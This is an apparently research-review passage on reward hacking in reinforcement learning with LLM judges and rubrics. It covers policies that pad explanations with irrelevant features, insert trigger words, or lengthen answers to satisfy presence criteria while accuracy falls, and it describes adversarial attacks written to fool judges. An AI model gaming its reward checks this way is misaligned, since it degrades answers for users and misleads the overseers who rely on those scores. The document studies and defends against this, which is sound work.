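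How much harm an error does also depends on what else the policy changes to trigger it. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start and still did mostly correct arithmetic, though it stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the policy began writing imitation code with invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The policy could have added either word to a correct solution, so one could not have told from the checker's rule alone which word would do more harm.

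### Dating the onset from training logs

A normal training run has no separate clean score, so CHERRL introduces an agent that looks for reward hacking in the logs. The agent can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not how much of a reward came from the bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what shortcut the policy has learned, counts how often the shortcut occurs and narrows down when it began.

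Using Qwen3.5-plus, the agent dated the onset of hacking within the table's range in four of the six hacked runs, and 5 or 6 steps too early in the other two. Its total error against the main onset dates was 120 steps, compared with 198 to 420 for general-purpose coding agents. A simpler monitor that read a few answers at fixed intervals missed the hacking entirely in three runs. The agent cost about five cents per log.

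The result is promising, but all six logs contained hacking, so the test can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The two runs without hacking would have been a natural check. The features were also easy to count once the agent had noticed them. A policy that learns to omit the dose and write vaguely instead may not produce a repeated phrase to search for.

### Explanations that a program can score

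The clean score in CHERRL still comes from a language model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the intended score for every answer. The task is to explain the decisions of gates, which are lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's requests based on ten features, such as the user's role, the login level, the type of data and its destination. The policy sees the request, the rules and the decision, and writes an explanation of two to four sentences.

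A good explanation cites the features that determined the decision and no others. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can try them all. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision whatever the other features are. It is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. Precision P is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal set, and recall R is the largest share of any single minimal set that the explanation covers. The true reward is

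r* = 2PR / (P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

One explanation from late in training, about a blocked email from an intern, cites eight features, but only three matter. Recall is 1 and precision is 3/8, so the true reward is 0.55.

The sufficiency proxy, one of the faulty checkers, measures only how fully the cited features determine the decision. An explanation that cites eight features, including the three relevant ones, scores 1.00 because those features determine the decision completely. Citing more features never lowers the score. Arunkumar and colleagues call a checker optimistic if it scores explanations above their true reward on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below.

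### Seven ways to be wrong

The team built seven kinds of faulty checker and trained a 4B Qwen model against each for 150 steps. They also calculated how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. The table gives the model's true reward on 96 cases from gates it had not seen in training, and any second figure comes from a repeat run with another random seed. The model's true reward started at 0.731.

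| Checker | Fault | Tendency | Prefers the worse explanation | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program (control) | None | – | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency proxy | Ignores irrelevant features | Optimistic | 20.9% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Counts relevant features but has no precision term | Optimistic | 19.3% | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | Optimistic | 45.3% | 0.714 |
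| 5% noise | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | Pessimistic | 8.0% | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | Pessimistic | 19.2% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | Pessimistic | 35.1% | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | Slightly optimistic | 3.6% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the gate's rules | Pessimistic | 6.6% | 0.875, 0.840 |
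| Language-model judge | Claude Haiku identifies the cited features | Pessimistic | 9.0% | 0.865 |

With the exact program, the policy improved to an average of 0.871. With the sufficiency proxy, it ended about 0.2 lower and did worse than before training. In the first of those runs, the proxy's own average score was 0.940, so a developer who saw only that number would have thought training had gone very well.

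The policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, although the explanations became shorter. Monitoring length would therefore not have revealed the padding, though it would have raised suspicion in the runs with GPT-4o-mini.

The outcome-only checker failed differently. It usually gave all the explanations in a group the same reward, because the policy nearly always stated the right decision. As a result, the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The outdated and coarse checkers often gave the wrong score but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and they did little harm.

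Arunkumar and colleagues summarise these results with a formula:

loss of true reward ≈ β · s · u

Here, s is how often the checker prefers the worse explanation, and u is the share of training steps in which rewards differ within a group. The coefficient β is 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The proposed reason is that an optimistic checker rewards a bad habit the policy can learn, while a pessimistic checker mostly withholds reward from good answers.

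The coefficients fell to 0.565 and 0.175 when the team repeated the experiment with different software. Across ten comparisons with two small models, the harm from the sufficiency proxy ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. It was positive every time and larger than two standard errors in seven of the ten. Changes in numerical precision and in the number of trained parameters did not explain the difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training against this checker leads to padding, but it can't be used to predict how much harm another optimistic checker would do.

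### What each design can establish

CHERRL uses open-ended questions and ordinary rubrics, so it is closer to how developers train models. Because the team adds only one bonus, it can trace a change in behaviour to one cause. The clean score is less certain. Two authors regraded answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the policy also learned to fool the first judge, the clean score would not show it.

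The exact program can't be fooled in that way, but it relies on text matching to identify which features an explanation cites, and no one checked this step against human readings. The program can also calculate the wrong quantity exactly. When the team tested the policies on real access rules, the padding policy had the highest average score, 0.779, because citing nearly everything works well when there are few features to choose from. The differences between policies were within the margin of error, but the score clearly did not reveal the padding.

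Neither experiment closely imitates a weak judge that misreads a criterion. CHERRL adds its bonus to a competent judge's score. The sufficiency proxy applies its rule perfectly, but the rule has no penalty for irrelevant features, so it is more like an incomplete rubric than a bad judge. Only the run with Claude Haiku tests a language model's reading, and that run showed no measurable harm. But Haiku only had to identify which features an explanation mentioned, and the team trained just one policy this way.

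### Implications for small judges

Neither experiment varied the judge's size, so neither can show that small judges are easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared judges from 0.5 to 35 billion parameters and found that size was a poor predictor of how easily a judge could be exploited. The smallest, a specialised answer checker called xVerify, accepted each empty response on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted one empty response on 69% of problems and another on 86%.

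Accuracy on ordinary answers also did not predict how often policies would exploit a judge. When the team retested the two 1.5B judges from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the one fine-tuned to check answers was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the other judge in one of three.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the empty responses, but policies often produce, on their own, on-topic answers that lack the required claim. Even a moderate rate of false credit from a small judge would therefore give these answers high exposure. The risk should be greatest on criteria the policy seldom meets, because a falsely credited answer then stands out within its group.

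A developer can estimate this before training by sampling answers from the policy and checking which kinds the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu and colleagues measured how common each pattern was using 4,000 samples per policy, about 5% of what one training run generates. The estimate predicts only which error the policy will exploit first. Later in several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted even more readily overtook the first, so a developer would need to repeat the check as the policy changes.

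## When a strong judge applies an incomplete rubric

An ordinary rubric, like the sufficiency proxy in the access-rule experiment, may fail to penalise padding even when the judge applies it perfectly. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore distinguish hacking the judge, where a policy gets credit for criteria it hasn't met, from hacking the rubric, where the policy does meet more criteria but its answers get worse in ways the criteria don't cover.

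Yang and colleagues compared the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's, which can reveal judge hacking. This comparison doesn't detect rubric hacking, because two judges that correctly apply the same incomplete rubric will agree. Detecting rubric hacking requires a verdict that doesn't depend on the rubric.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model's answers on 500 prompts with those of the policy they had trained on medical prompts using the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) compared the answers with and without the rubric. Without the rubric, each panel model saw every pair in both orders, rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities, and then gave each answer an overall rating.

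With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. In the paper's cross-tabulation of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, these figures are 86.3% and 82.2%. On 304 of those prompts, the panel chose the trained policy with the rubric and the starting model without it, while the opposite happened on 8.

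The training judge's errors can't explain this reversal, because that judge wasn't used in either comparison. The panel applied the rubric itself and still favoured the trained policy. The table shows the average ratings without a rubric, and its last column comes from a repeat of the comparison on HealthBench.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
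| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three models rated the trained policy higher on completeness and lower overall, though Gemini's overall rating fell almost twice as far as Claude's (1.39 points against 0.74).

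Training with the strong judge raised the policy's HealthBench score by about 10 points, but this is limited evidence that its answers improved overall. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it can share the training rubrics' blind spots. The panel preferred the trained policy on 68% of untied prompts when it used HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, but without them it preferred the starting model on 57%.

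The decline was smaller on HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder effects to its more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics can't explain the ratings in the table, because the policy never trained on them and the judges didn't see them. A likelier reason is that the policy's answers to these prompts grew to only 1.7 times their original length, instead of 2.8.

The paper also compares the four training runs, apparently using only GPT-5.4's ratings, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the panel's averages. Training with the weak judge lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points on medical prompts and 1.65 on science prompts. Training with the strong judge lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. The strong judge made the decline much smaller, but even on science prompts, where it did best, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model.

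### Criteria for what to include and what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, while an absence criterion requires an answer to be free of some error or fault. All seven criteria in the bicarbonate rubric are presence criteria, including the only one with a negative weight. That criterion penalises an answer for not mentioning the risk of rapid overcorrection, so a policy can avoid the penalty by adding a warning.

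A language model sorted the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. The table gives each type's share of the total weight and how often answers met its criteria before and after training, in percent. A further 1.1% of the weight fits neither group.

| Type | Example (shortened) | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Discusses treatment options | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
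| List of items | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Particular statement | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Safety advice | Advises consulting a healthcare provider | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Style | Uses clear language without jargon | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| **All presence criteria** | | 90.2 | 27.6 | 42.5 |
| Correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
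| Constraint | Does not invent eligibility criteria | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| **All absence criteria** | | 8.6 | 51.6 | 49.6 |

After training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose by 14.9 points, and the share of absence criteria it met fell by 2.0 points. Given the criteria's weights, the first change adds about 13.4 points to the average score, and the second subtracts less than 0.2. Even if the policy had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points and still scored 9 points higher than before training.

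Yes-or-no verdicts weaken the penalty further. One false statement is enough to fail a criterion against incorrect statements, so additional ones don't lower the score on that criterion. Before training, the model met correctness criteria only about a third of the time, so additional false statements often carried no further penalty from the start.

HealthBench's rubrics are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria. The pattern there was similar but weaker. The trained policy met 8.7 points more of the presence criteria and 0.3 points fewer of the absence criteria.

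### More claims and more wrong ones

Over the medical run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The team also extracted the factual claims from answers at several checkpoints and found that both the total number of claims and the number of wrong ones rose.

Hard questions produce both low scores and many errors, so pooling all the answers would hide any link between rubric scores and errors. The team therefore subtracted each question's average across checkpoints from its value at each checkpoint. If answers to one question contain 2, 4 and 6 wrong claims at three checkpoints, the values become −2, 0 and +2. The adjusted values measure how answers to the same question changed during training.

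On this measure, satisfaction of presence criteria correlated with answer length at 0.53, with the number of claims at 0.44 and with the number of wrong claims at 0.20. Satisfaction of absence criteria had practically no correlation with length or the number of claims, and a slightly negative one with the number of wrong claims (−0.08). On HealthBench, the correlation between satisfaction of presence criteria and the number of wrong claims was only 0.07.

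This is weak evidence of causation, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences in difficulty but not the effect of training time. Answer length, the number of claims and satisfaction of presence criteria all rise during training, so they would correlate even if none of them affected the others.

The share of claims that were wrong did not correlate with how many presence criteria an answer met (−0.01). Answers that met more of these criteria made more claims, but the individual claims were no less reliable. This matters for the fall in factual correctness because the judges' instructions tied that rating to the number of errors, with 7 for no errors, 5 for one or two, and 3 for three or four. An answer with ten claims and one error would get 5, while one with thirty claims and three errors would get 3, although both are wrong equally often.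 A patient may well be worse off with three false statements than with one, but the drop of 0.85 doesn't show that the policy became more careless. Its answers met the rubric's own correctness criteria slightly more often after training.

### What a policy learns from specific criteria

The policy never sees the rubric in training or testing and learns only which habits earn reward. The rubrics average 26 criteria, nearly all of them about things to include, so adding another plausible sentence may earn credit and will rarely lower the score. A detailed rubric guides the judge's grading, but through the reward it also trains the policy to insert certain kinds of material.

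*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme case of this with the same starting model and medical dataset. In a small test, its training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, matched frontier models' verdicts on criteria more closely than GPT-OSS-120B did. But the average answer grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and GPT-5.4, using the same rubric-free instructions, preferred the trained policy to the starting model only 3.1% of the time.

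One of the prompts asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The trained policy answers, signs off with "Stay well!", and then starts again under a new heading. It does this several times and recommends the same antihistamine, cetirizine, in four lists. The share of sentences that GPT-5.4 judged both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. By a rough estimate, the useful material doubled while everything else grew about fivefold.

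More direct evidence comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Both changes are within the noise, since a paraphrase with the same meaning moved the reward by about 1 point. A policy could therefore drop the key advice, mention one extra item and still earn a much higher reward.

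Specific criteria still offer some protection because they are harder to satisfy by adding generic text. In the medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues, criterion satisfaction rose by 34.9 points for safety advice, 23.4 for topics, 18.1 for lists and 12.5 for particular statements. A policy can add advice to see a doctor to almost any answer, but it needs specific knowledge to state the right fact about plasma volume.

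Rubric authors can rarely be as specific about errors as about content. The bicarbonate question has one recommended dose, which a criterion can name, but the rest of the answer can be wrong in many ways. An absence criterion must either name an error that the author anticipated or be as broad as "contains no medically incorrect statements". The broad version requires the judge to check every claim against its own knowledge, which a specific rubric was supposed to spare a small judge from doing.

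The problem is that the criterion is broad, not that it asks for something to be absent. Pan and colleagues found that judges checked instructions to leave something out about as accurately as instructions to include something, but the instructions in their benchmark usually named the thing to leave out.

### How much depends on the judges' instructions

The rubric-free comparison still gives the judge criteria. Its instructions list five qualities, require the judge to count false claims, and specify that a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. This amounts to a generic rubric aimed at the habits the trained policy had picked up, which might explain the result. Language-model judges often favour long answers, but that bias can't explain the result because it would have helped the trained policy.

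Results from Ryu and colleagues suggest that the judge's instructions matter a great deal. They retested several of their policies with a different rubric-free prompt. One policy, whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, beat the starting model 20.7% of the time under the original instructions and 88.6% under the new ones. Another policy's win rate rose from 14.3% to 65.2%. Both wrote longer answers than the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated, so a preference for the starting model could plausibly disappear under other instructions. Ryu and colleagues describe this test as a sign of robustness because their own method still did well, but they left out the policy trained with the standard reward, which would have tested the reversal.

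The choice of judge can matter just as much. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a 4B Qwen3 policy in each of four subjects and had two judge models compare its answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric. The judges disagreed sharply in science, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in 90.3%. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek in 66% of decided pairs and Luna in 94%. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained policy.

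The medical reversal therefore has support from judges in several model families, while the science result looks much less secure. The 78.4% figure reflects what three models preferred under one set of instructions. It doesn't measure what share of patients or physicians would have preferred the shorter answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also includes a check that more plausibly represents physicians' views. It scored its medical policies on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and training didn't use. Under one criterion, an answer must not bury an emergency referral in a long text. On this criterion, the untrained model scored 54.1% and the trained policy 26.0%, even though training raised the score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics from 26.6% to 32.1%. The verdicts still came from a model, DeepSeek, which agreed with individual physicians slightly less than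 they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65).

Part of that fall may come from judge errors. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the training judge's family passed the trained policy's answer when DeepSeek failed it, up from about a quarter before training. The study therefore doesn't separate rubric hacking from judge hacking as clearly as the panel's two comparisons do.

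### Weights, length and sums

Mahmoud and colleagues list reweighting the criteria as a next step, and both later studies tried it. Ryu and colleagues had a language model raise the weights of the absence criteria. The policy's win rate against the starting model rose from 3.1% to 8.5% on the medical test set but fell from 7.1% to 6.3% on HealthBench. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weights of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests. The policy scored 25.3% on the physicians' criteria, about the same as the 26.0% without these changes.

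Low weights on the absence criteria are probably not the main problem. A higher weight has no effect on faults the rubric doesn't mention. It also does little when all answers in a group fail the same correctness criterion, because GRPO learns only from differences within the group.

Length alone doesn't explain the decline either. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but raised the score on the physicians' criteria only to 27.1%.

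*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss to how the reward adds up criteria, which lets a policy make up for a missed emergency referral with several easy extras. To test this, its team kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the judge's verdicts became a score. The policy scored 34.9% when a group of criteria earned credit only if all of them held, and 36.7% when the judge gave one rating for the whole checklist. These changes recovered 9 to 11 of the 28 points lost, so adding up separate verdicts explains only part of the loss, and missing criteria and judge errors may also contribute.

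Ryu and colleagues tested the missing penalty more directly. They kept the rubric score R and added precision P, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. Their reward is 2PR / (P + R), the same formula the access-rule experiment used for its true reward. An unnecessary sentence therefore lowers the reward even if the rubric contains few or no absence criteria.

The policy trained this way beat the starting model 68.0% of the time, with answers averaging 3,533 characters. Its rubric score was 32.5%, only slightly below the 35.7% reached under the standard reward and well above the 22.6% before training. This is the strongest evidence that the missing penalty causes much of the decline, since the prompts, rubrics and training judge stayed the same. But the new reward also trains the policy towards the concise, accurate answers that GPT-5.4's instructions favour,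 so some of the improvement was to be expected. The policy also won 84.8% of comparisons under the other set of instructions.

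## Changing the rubric: narrower criteria and criteria against gaming

A developer who can't afford a stronger judge can still edit the rubric. Narrower criteria make it harder for an answer to pass only by covering the right topic. The developer can also describe a trick in the rubric and instruct the judge not to reward it. Teams at Meta and Amazon have tried both kinds of edit, but only the Amazon team measured how often a judge credits answers that merely look compliant. The Meta teams mainly measured how often judges agreed with preferred answers or expert labels, and how good the trained policies were. Those measures can improve even while answers still only look compliant.

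### Splitting criteria that most answers meet

A criterion that nearly every answer meets can't help a judge tell the answers apart. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD) on this idea in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*.

A language model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes an initial list of criteria. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones. RRD discards a proposal that favours answers from the small Llama-3-8B over answers from GPT-4o, on the assumption that GPT-4o's are better. It also discards a proposal if an existing criterion covers most of its meaning. The process stops after 15 rejections.

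One test question asks whether a student's reputation for dishonesty is admissible evidence when his former roommate sues him for malicious prosecution. An initial criterion requires the answer to consider the legal elements of that claim correctly, so the judge has to identify them itself. The final version lists them: someone started criminal proceedings, the proceedings ended in the plaintiff's favour, there was no probable cause, and there was malice. The judge can compare the answer with this list, but it has to check four elements to reach one verdict.

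Splitting also produces criteria that overlap, and a plain sum would then count the same strength several times. RRD therefore sets the weights to

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) · 1

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the verdicts, which records how strongly they rise and fall together, and 1 is a column of ones. Suppose three criteria have equal variance, two of them correlate at 0.8, and the third is independent. If the independent criterion gets a weight of 1, the other two get about 0.75 each, so together they count for 1.49 instead of 2. Two almost identical criteria would still count for 1.41, so the formula reduces double counting without removing it.

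Shen and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how often the combined criteria pick the worse of two answers. In the simplest case, with n equally weighted criteria, it is

P(error) ≤ exp( −n·μ² / (2σ²·[1 + (n − 1)·ρ]) )

Here μ measures how strongly each verdict leans towards the better answer, σ² is the variance of the verdict's noise, and ρ is the correlation between the criteria's errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, every extra criterion lowers the limit. At a correlation of 0.2, going from 7 to 20 criteria raises the factor n / [1 + (n − 1)·ρ] only from 3.2 to 4.2, and no number of criteria can raise it above 5.

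The derivation assumes that μ is positive for every criterion. Whether μ is positive depends on the judge as well as the criterion's wording. If a weak judge can't check a narrow criterion, its verdict may be close to random or may favour the worse answer, and adding more such criteria won't help.

### Large judges gain too

Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, each apparently using rubrics it had written itself. They used 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, which covers difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They also used PPE, which has about 10,200 pairs with human preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. The judge gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which it chose the better answer.

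| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, correlation-based weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

RRD raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 17.7 points and Llama's by 7.4. (The paper's text gives 6.6 for Llama, which doesn't match its table.) Both judges did much worse with rubrics written from the prompt alone than with no rubric. Ties may explain part of this, because two answers that meet the same criteria get the same score. RRD increased the average number of criteria in a JudgeBench rubric from 7.4 to about 20, so some of its gain may come from breaking ties.

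Much of GPT-4o's gain also depended on having sample answers from another model. When all the sample answers came from GPT-4o, RRD reached only 62.3%, compared with 72.4% when they all came from Gemini. Shen and colleagues credit the variety of reasoning styles, but Gemini's answers alone worked almost as well as the mixture. A simpler explanation is that Gemini's answers contained information GPT-4o lacked, and the criteria gave GPT-4o some of it, much as reference answers did in the Scale AI experiments.

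These results contradict the idea that large judges have little to gain from specific criteria. They don't show whether small judges would gain more, since the study tested none. Size may also be the wrong measure of judge capacity here, because GPT-4o without a rubric was a weak judge on JudgeBench, doing little better than guessing. Llama started from about the same accuracy and gained less than half as much, possibly because it wrote worse criteria or applied them less well.

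### Thirty criteria for a short email

Another example shows how splitting can go wrong. A user wants a sales email to online shop owners about making their websites faster. The email should be as short as possible and focus on the money the owners would make.

The initial rubric has seven criteria, including a 100-word limit on the email and an instruction to avoid jargon and technical details. The final rubric has 30 criteria, and a vague one about concise language has replaced the word limit. Others now reward naming the technologies involved, outlining the process, telling a story, citing statistics and giving specific dollar amounts. Two criteria reward better search rankings, and two reward tailoring the email to the recipient's business, although RRD is supposed to remove overlaps.

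An email that met all 30 criteria would be long, but the user wanted a short one. It would also probably contain invented figures, since the prompt supplies none. The initial rubric had two criteria about things to avoid and the final one has none, so RRD made the shortage of such criteria worse in this case.

The splitting rule may be responsible. If most of the sample emails had fewer than 100 words, RRD would have treated the limit as too broad, however much it mattered to the user. The comparison with Llama-3-8B could also remove a length limit if the weaker model wrote shorter emails. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this filter can fail where people prefer brevity or caution, and recommend turning it off or adjusting it in such cases.

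Dropping a criterion that every answer meets does no harm when ranking a fixed set of answers, but it can do harm in training, because the policy changes. If every answer is within a length limit at the start, the limit provides no reward signal at that point, but it would begin to matter as soon as the policy learned that longer answers score higher.

### Training on the narrower criteria

Shen and colleagues trained two small policies on 4,000 ordinary user prompts, with GPT-4o writing the rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. The Qwen3-4B policy's reward rose by 150% to 160% with RRD's rubrics, compared with 10% to 20% with other rubrics. These percentages are weak evidence about the quality of the answers, because each policy's reward came from its own rubrics. A harder rubric lowers the starting score, so the same improvement is a larger percentage. Reward hacking would also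 raise the percentage.

BiGGen Bench and the hard part of HealthBench provide a fairer comparison. The scores are in percent.

| Reward used in training | Qwen3-4B, BiGGen | Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B, BiGGen | Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.9 | 55.9 | 67.0 | 37.1 |
| Judge without a rubric | 78.5 | 57.0 | 66.3 | 44.1 |
| Rubrics written with sample answers | 79.2 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 47.2 |
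| *Chasing the Tail* | 78.6 | 58.7 | 67.3 | 47.5 |
| RRD, correlation-based weights | 82.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 49.3 |

RRD did best in every column, by 3.6 and 3.8 points on BiGGen Bench and by 2.4 and 1.8 on HealthBench. The table has no error bars, and the HealthBench leads are smaller than the gap Yang and colleagues saw between two runs of the same setting, so those leads could be due to chance. Both benchmarks grade with rubrics, and Shen and colleagues didn't test for surface compliance.

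### Finding criteria by comparing answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the rival method in the table, repeatedly refines a rubric until it separates answers that are already good. This matters late in training, when most of the policy's answers are decent and a coarse rubric gives them all the same score. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the method did about as well as rubrics written in a single pass with sample answers. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 67.6% with it and 66.8% with the single-pass rubrics. Shen and colleagues developed a competing method, so their figures may understate how well *Chasing the Tail* works.

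RRD takes its sample answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, so its criteria reflect differences between those models' answers. The policy may later develop habits that neither model has. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by generating criteria during training. In principle, this could add a criterion against a new trick soon after the policy starts to use it, but only if some of the compared answers don't use the trick and the model writing the criteria identifies it as a fault. A weak model might treat confident self-praise as a strength and write a criterion that rewards it.

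Human preferences can also supply the comparisons. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) started with 1,000 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. For each pair, a model listed 5 to 15 qualities on which the answers differed. The team then merged similar qualities and selected about 20 criteria. On one dataset, this reduced 3,151 candidates to 711, then to the 40 most common, and finally to 20.

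Criteria such as "state the main conclusion first" apply to many prompts, so they are less specific than a rubric for a single question. A flaw in one can also affect every prompt that uses it, so careful testing is more worthwhile.

### Testing a rubric by attacking it

Roy and colleagues audit a rubric together with the judge that applies it, on four axes:

- **Structural adequacy:** each criterion should cover one behaviour, have a clear scope, not contradict itself, and describe something a judge can observe in the answer.
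- **Reliability:** different judges should give similar scores, and the same judge should give similar scores when it repeats the task or reads a paraphrase of the criterion.
- **Preference fit:** the rubric should help the judge pick the answers people prefer, and its criteria should measure different things.
- **Adversarial robustness:** an answer shouldn't get a high score while violating the purpose of the criterion.

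The last axis comes closest to measuring surface compliance directly. An attacking model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, reads a criterion and writes an answer meant to score well without serving the criterion's purpose. DeepSeek-V3 then scores the answer from 0 to 10. If the score is at least 7, Mistral-Large-3 classifies the answer as an exploit or as genuinely good. The verified fool rate is the share of all attacks that score at least 7 and are confirmed as exploits. There were 500 attacks per criterion.

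The 20 discovered criteria had a fool rate of 46.4%. Roy and colleagues argue that concrete criteria are easier to exploit because they give the attacker a precise target. If a criterion requires evidence for every claim, the attacker can add citations and technical vocabulary without supporting the claims. They cite AgentEval as evidence, a rubric with four abstract criteria and a fool rate of 33.0%.

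The paper's own results don't fit this explanation well, because abstract wording evidently doesn't protect a rubric by itself. Inverse CAI, another method for deriving rubrics, produced fewer than three criteria on average. The paper describes these criteria as generic too, yet Inverse CAI had the highest fool rate of all, at 51.7%.

Agreement between judges didn't protect against gaming either. Agreement among three judges (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.58 with AgentEval's criteria and 0.56 with Inverse CAI's, although the fool rates differed by almost 19 points. Judges can agree because they all credit the same superficial feature.

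A single judge also applies such criteria somewhat inconsistently. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair five times using the 20 discovered criteria, and its verdicts disagreed across the five runs on 26.3% of the pairs. When the team paraphrased the criteria, the rank correlation between the results averaged about 0.60. A small improvement after rewording criteria could therefore be due to chance, so it needs repeated tests.

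### Repairing a criterion

To lower the fool rate, a model rewrites each criterion using a fixed set of repairs and examples of the judge's mistakes, including successful attacks. The examples below are abridged from the paper.

| Repair | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit when the criterion applies | Give 0 for complete code if the user didn't ask for code |
| Refuse to reward a surface feature | Don't reward headings or bullet points that add no content |
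| Cap the score | Give at most 2 out of 5 if the answer contains a false claim |
| Split the criterion | Judge helpfulness, accuracy and safety separately |
| Describe something observable | Replace "good reasoning" with stated assumptions and intermediate steps |
| Name a known trick | Citing papers without discussing their content isn't expertise |
| Stop strengths from offsetting a basic failure | Cap the total if the answer isn't correct |

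One criterion originally rewarded strong reasoning and deeper analytical engagement with the problem. The repaired criterion requires the answer to identify its assumptions, show the intermediate steps and reach conclusions that follow from the premises. The answer gets at most 2 out of 5 if a step contradicts a premise or the conclusion doesn't follow.

The old wording made it easy to reward text that merely sounded analytical. The new wording specifies what the judge should look for, but the cap only works if the judge can follow the argument. A weak judge might find sections headed "Assumptions" and "Steps", miss the faulty conclusion, and give full marks.

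The team kept a repair only if, on separate development data, it lowered the fool rate without making the judges less reliable. Across four datasets, the average fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed (0.531 to 0.519). The reduction ranged from 6.5 to 15.9 points. Without the reliability requirement, the fool rate fell further, to 29.9%, but agreement dropped to 0.488.

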